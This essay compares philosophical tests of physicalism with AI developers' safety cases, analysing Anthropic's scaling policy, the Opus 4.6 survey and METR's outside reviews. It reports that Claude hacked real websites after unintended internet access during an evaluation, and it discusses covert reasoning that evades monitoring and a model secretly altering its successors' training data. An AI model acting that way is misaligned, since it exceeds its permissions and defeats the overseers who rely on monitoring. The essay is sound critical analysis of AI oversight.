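Suppose a complete physics includes a mental particle. If physicists need the particle to explain billiard balls as well as people, physicalism can still be true on Dahan's version but is false on Wilson's. If they need it only to explain people, physicalism is false on both versions, because physicists have just added a theory of psychology to a theory of physics. Dahan applies the same test to living and non-living things, in case a future physics includes a vital force.

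Charged objects need laws that uncharged ones don't, and nobody thinks this refutes physicalism, so Dahan specifies that the two groups of objects must differ in some non-physical property, such as having a mind. This weakens the condition, because we need some idea of what is non-physical before we can apply it, and that is close to what we wanted to find out.

### Who loses from doubt

Neither approach needs a full account of its subject. Just as Wilson doesn't have to list the contents of future physics, an AI developer doesn't have to know exactly how much help a novice needs to build a weapon, as long as it can show that its model gives far less.

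The parallel fails when the evidence is inconclusive. Dahan's condition concerns the laws of complete physics, so nobody can check it today. Dahan's argument doesn't depend on checking it, because the argument is meant only to show that physicalism has a meaning and could turn out to be false. But a developer with a finished model has to decide what to do with it in the meantime, and the via negativa is no help with that decision.

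The table compares two rules a developer could follow after testing three models and estimating the chance that each is over a threshold.

| Chance that the model is over the threshold | Safeguards only if the developer is 90% sure it is over | Safeguards unless the developer is 95% sure it is under |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | No | No |
| 40% | No | Yes |
| 95% | Yes | Yes |

The rules disagree only about the middle model. It is probably under the threshold, so the strict rule will usually impose safeguards that the model doesn't need. But the strict rule also removes the developer's reason to avoid looking for danger. A company that ran no tests would never be 90% sure of anything, so it would never have to apply safeguards under the lenient rule but would have to apply them to every model under the strict one.

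The strict rule still needs a named capability, since no developer could rule out dangers that nobody has thought of.

### Building a case from inability

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. The simplest kind for an AI model argues that the model couldn't cause the harm even if somebody wanted it to. For a biological weapon, the case might make four claims:

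- A novice could not build the weapon without help at a certain task.
- The model failed realistic tests of that task.
- The testers tried at least as hard to get good results as an attacker would.
- The model will not improve enough to matter before the next round of tests.

The argument fails if any of these claims is false, and good test results support only the second. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests fixed in advance and began requiring an affirmative case that each model was far enough from its thresholds. It said safety case methods had inspired the new process. Testers had to match the effort they expected from attackers and estimate informally how further training would change the results. They also had to repeat the full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) or six months of other improvements.

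Anthropic applied this rule to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its policy at the time allowed ordinary safeguards only if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Opus 4 had come close to the company's limit in the trial of attack planning, so Anthropic could not show that it was far enough away. The company activated its stronger safeguards, called ASL-3, without concluding that the model had crossed the threshold. These safeguards include classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, payments to people who find ways around the classifiers, and better protection against theft of the model.

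So Anthropic was able to make a definite decision even though the evidence was unclear, partly because the safeguards were ready. It had published its plans for them the previous October, seven months before it needed them. A developer that hasn't built the safeguards it would need if it couldn't rule out a capability will be under pressure to conclude that the capability is absent.

### Opus 4.6 and a survey of 16 people

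Anthropic had more trouble ruling out automated AI research. Its policy included a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model reached if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. For a model over this threshold, Anthropic had to write a different kind of affirmative case, identifying the main risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals and explaining how the company had reduced them.

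On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. When it launched Opus 4.5, Anthropic had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than that one, and it published the Opus 4.6 report on the day of the announcement. Anthropic thus did some of what the threshold requires, although it had not found that the model had reached it.

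The evidence for the finding was thin. It came mainly from a survey of only 16 employees, which asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. According to METR, the most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. A respondent who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was zero, so even a unanimous result could not have shown that the chance was low.

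Five of the 16 at first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of another threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question again, but Anthropic still counted that person among those who thought the model fell short. METR had no reason to think anyone had strongly pressured the five, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. But Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, so nobody would have found out if some of the other 11 had also misread the question.

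The survey also told employees that it was one of the company's main inputs for "ruling out or in" the next safety level, and asked about abilities "we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording might encourage people to understate what the model could do.

METR also found a gap in Anthropic's argument that a model unable to automate AI research could not dangerously speed it up. If models ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the overall direction, progress could still become much faster. So Anthropic could have been right that the model lacked the ability it tested for and still have missed the danger.

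METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on its own tests and on the months since the model's release, in which nobody had credibly reported that Opus 4.6 was automating any dangerous field of science. The lack of such reports is good evidence, but a developer can't have it when deciding whether to release a model.

### When developers can't rule out any model

Requiring developers to rule out a capability distinguishes between models only while they can still rule it out for some of them. For known biological and chemical weapons, developers can largely no longer do this for frontier models. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads Anthropic's current policy as calling for ASL-3 protections on essentially all of its future models. The threshold can still separate small models from large ones, but it does not show which large models are more dangerous.

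Anthropic dealt with AI research differently. Two weeks after its decision on Opus 4.6, it replaced AI R&D-4 with a much higher threshold, compressing two years of progress into one. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that this had been Anthropic's working definition of the level above AI R&D-4, and that the company no longer commits to the affirmative case AI R&D-4 required, although the new Risk Reports it publishes every three to six months may contain some of the same analysis. The higher threshold was easier to rule out, but a model that could do an entry-level researcher's whole job would no longer cross any threshold for AI research.

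Outside evaluators can't easily show that a capability is absent with their own tests. After failing to find an upper limit for Mythos 5 in June, METR wrote that it would need to develop additional hard tasks to set one by testing alone. For its September assessment of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) ran only a few tests itself and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee.

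Once a developer can't show that a model lacks an ability, it has to argue that its safeguards would prevent the harm. In its policy on misaligned models, Anthropic writes that a developer's case may at first "rely heavily on capability limitations", but that when the risk becomes harder to rule out, developers will probably also need to restrict and monitor their models and show that the models are not inclined to deceive people.

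Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* already combines these kinds of evidence. Its section on misalignment makes eight main claims. One is that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities, such as reasoning towards a goal without leaving signs of it. Others are that severe misalignment is unlikely and that Anthropic would probably prevent most of the resulting harm. As Mowshowitz reports, Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail if the models did have strong covert capabilities, because its monitoring depends on seeing what the models are doing.

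Another of the eight claims is that Anthropic has considered enough ways things could go wrong. Anthropic lists eight pathways to catastrophe, such as a model secretly altering its successors' training data. Mowshowitz thinks the list is useful but rejects the claim. He argues that if a company designs its defences around eight known pathways, its success against them is little evidence of how it would cope with a ninth. D1's problem with unlisted dangers therefore also affects arguments about safeguards.

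Safeguards can also fail without anybody noticing. In *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Constantin (2026) reported a disclosure from the same *Risk Report* that the filters had been missing from these chats for 11 months. Anthropic downgraded its verdict from February. The danger was probably much lower than if the filters had failed for everyone, because contractors are a smaller group than the public and the company presumably knows who they are. But any safety case that assumed the filters were always on would have been wrong during those months.

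Mowshowitz gives a similar example about monitoring. Claude had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times during an evaluation, and in three incidents it hacked real websites. Anthropic discovered this only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its old records.

A developer can also change which attackers its safeguards have to stop. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic changed the security standard so that it no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that a weapon-maker was more likely to get help by tricking the public version of the model than by having an employee steal it. That is plausible, but it means the claim that the safeguards were adequate applied only to the attackers the standard still covered.

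### What makes an argument strong

Since February 2026, Anthropic has applied the same approach to safeguards. Its policy recommends that developers "make a strong argument" about the remaining risk. For known weapons, they should argue that the model will not make individual users or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether they use it normally or steal it. The policy previously listed the controls that future models would need, but Anthropic explains that such lists had proved "overly rigid".

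Hempel's dilemma also applies to safeguards. A list of controls based on present knowledge will probably omit something needed for a future model. Requiring whatever would make a strong argument avoids omissions, but developers can't know exactly what would meet that requirement.

Anthropic acknowledges that one developer's view of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's", and writes that the best solution would be for third parties to decide which arguments are adequate. For now, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final judgment on the company's own reports.

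Mowshowitz thinks a policy like this hardly binds the company, because Anthropic promises to make a good argument and also decides whether the argument is good. "If all you have to do is make a self-convincing safety case," he writes, a company can always do so when enough depends on it. The old levels were supposed to force Anthropic to take an expensive precaution or admit that it hadn't. He also asks whether people who trust Anthropic to judge its own arguments would trust Meta or xAI to do the same. He grants that it is fair to reply that the obvious alternative is a government with an arbitrary veto over new models, which it could use to pressure companies for other reasons.

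The promise is also limited. The strong argument is one of Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not commit to following alone. Anthropic firmly requires the argument of itself only when it has a model over the research threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. If every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, Anthropic promises to do at least as much as they do to reduce risk, and to delay its work until it can. Mowshowitz points out that the most likely situation is a close race against a company with weaker safeguards, and the policy has no similar commitment for that case.

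Williams and Freund, who assessed the new policy for the research organisation GovAI, also disliked it at first. They worried most about the loss of Anthropic's earlier commitment to pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable. But they came to see the policy more favourably, partly because the old commitment had an escape clause and they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They also report Anthropic's argument that the old rules gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could be extremely expensive. On balance, they would rather a company be honest about what it will do than make commitments it won't keep.

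That argument supports dropping a promise Anthropic would have broken. It is a weaker defence of having so few firm promises left. Williams and Freund suggest some that Anthropic could easily have added, such as requiring its board to approve any model above a certain level. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the changes in October as necessary for flexibility.

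### A promise to follow the evidence

The new policy has something in common with Ney's view of physicalism as an oath to go wherever physics leads. The oath has no fixed content, so no discovery can refute it. Dahan sees advantages in this but thinks it weakens physicalism's central idea, because most people understand physicalism as a claim about the actual world.

Anthropic likewise calls its policy a "living document" and promises to update it as it learns more. A company behaves well when it follows the evidence, and no list of tests from 2023 would have been much use by 2026. But it is hard to show that a company has broken such a promise. If Anthropic releases a model that its earlier policy would have held back, it can explain, perhaps truthfully, that its understanding has improved.

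Physicalists who take the oath follow the findings of physicists, most of whom have no stake in whether physicalism is true. Anthropic promises to follow the evidence about its models, but it also produces most of that evidence, interprets it, and earns money if the answer is reassuring. For the promise to constrain Anthropic as the oath constrains a physicalist, someone outside the company has to produce some of the findings.

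### Reviewers from outside

Defenders of the new approach can reply that outside reviewers now do this, and that published reports give everyone else something to check. Mowshowitz had been sceptical of the Risk Reports, but wrote of the August one that he had been wrong. Anthropic had voluntarily disclosed a lot of new information, some of it alarming. The reports can't block a release, but a company that has to explain its reasoning in public may think harder. METR's criticism also had some effect, since METR expected Anthropic to correct its description of the survey.

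At first the reviewers had little independence. Anthropic could veto METR's review of the February report, though it didn't, and it could also veto a review of the August report's section on misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as relatively lightweight and based solely on the company's internal version of the report. They say that Anthropic made no redactions and that its feedback did not change their conclusions.

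The terms improved in October, when Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR would get access similar to an employee's and would publish its own findings. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should know how tests can mislead and should not own shares in the company they assess. It was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

The new access soon led to a disagreement. In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one early indicator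 implied an acceleration of 1.97.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In a separate assessment of the company in October, METR estimated that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts the uncertainty range at roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

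Readers can't do much to narrow that range themselves. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could freely share its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence that were missing. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgment, rather than on Anthropic's alone.

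METR's finding also shows that the burden of proof has changed. Under its 2024 approach, Anthropic would have had to treat a model that had plausibly crossed a threshold as over it, because nobody had ruled that out. Under the present policy, Anthropic considers the research threshold met only "if we determine" that one of its conditions holds, so a doubtful case counts as below the threshold. The immediate effect may be small, because METR reviewed the relevant section anyway and Anthropic would have to delay its work only if it had a clear lead, or if its competitors all had strong safeguards and it did less than they did to reduce risk. Anthropic could restore the earlier burden by treating the threshold as met unless it can show otherwise, but on METR's evidence it might then have to treat its current models as over the threshold.
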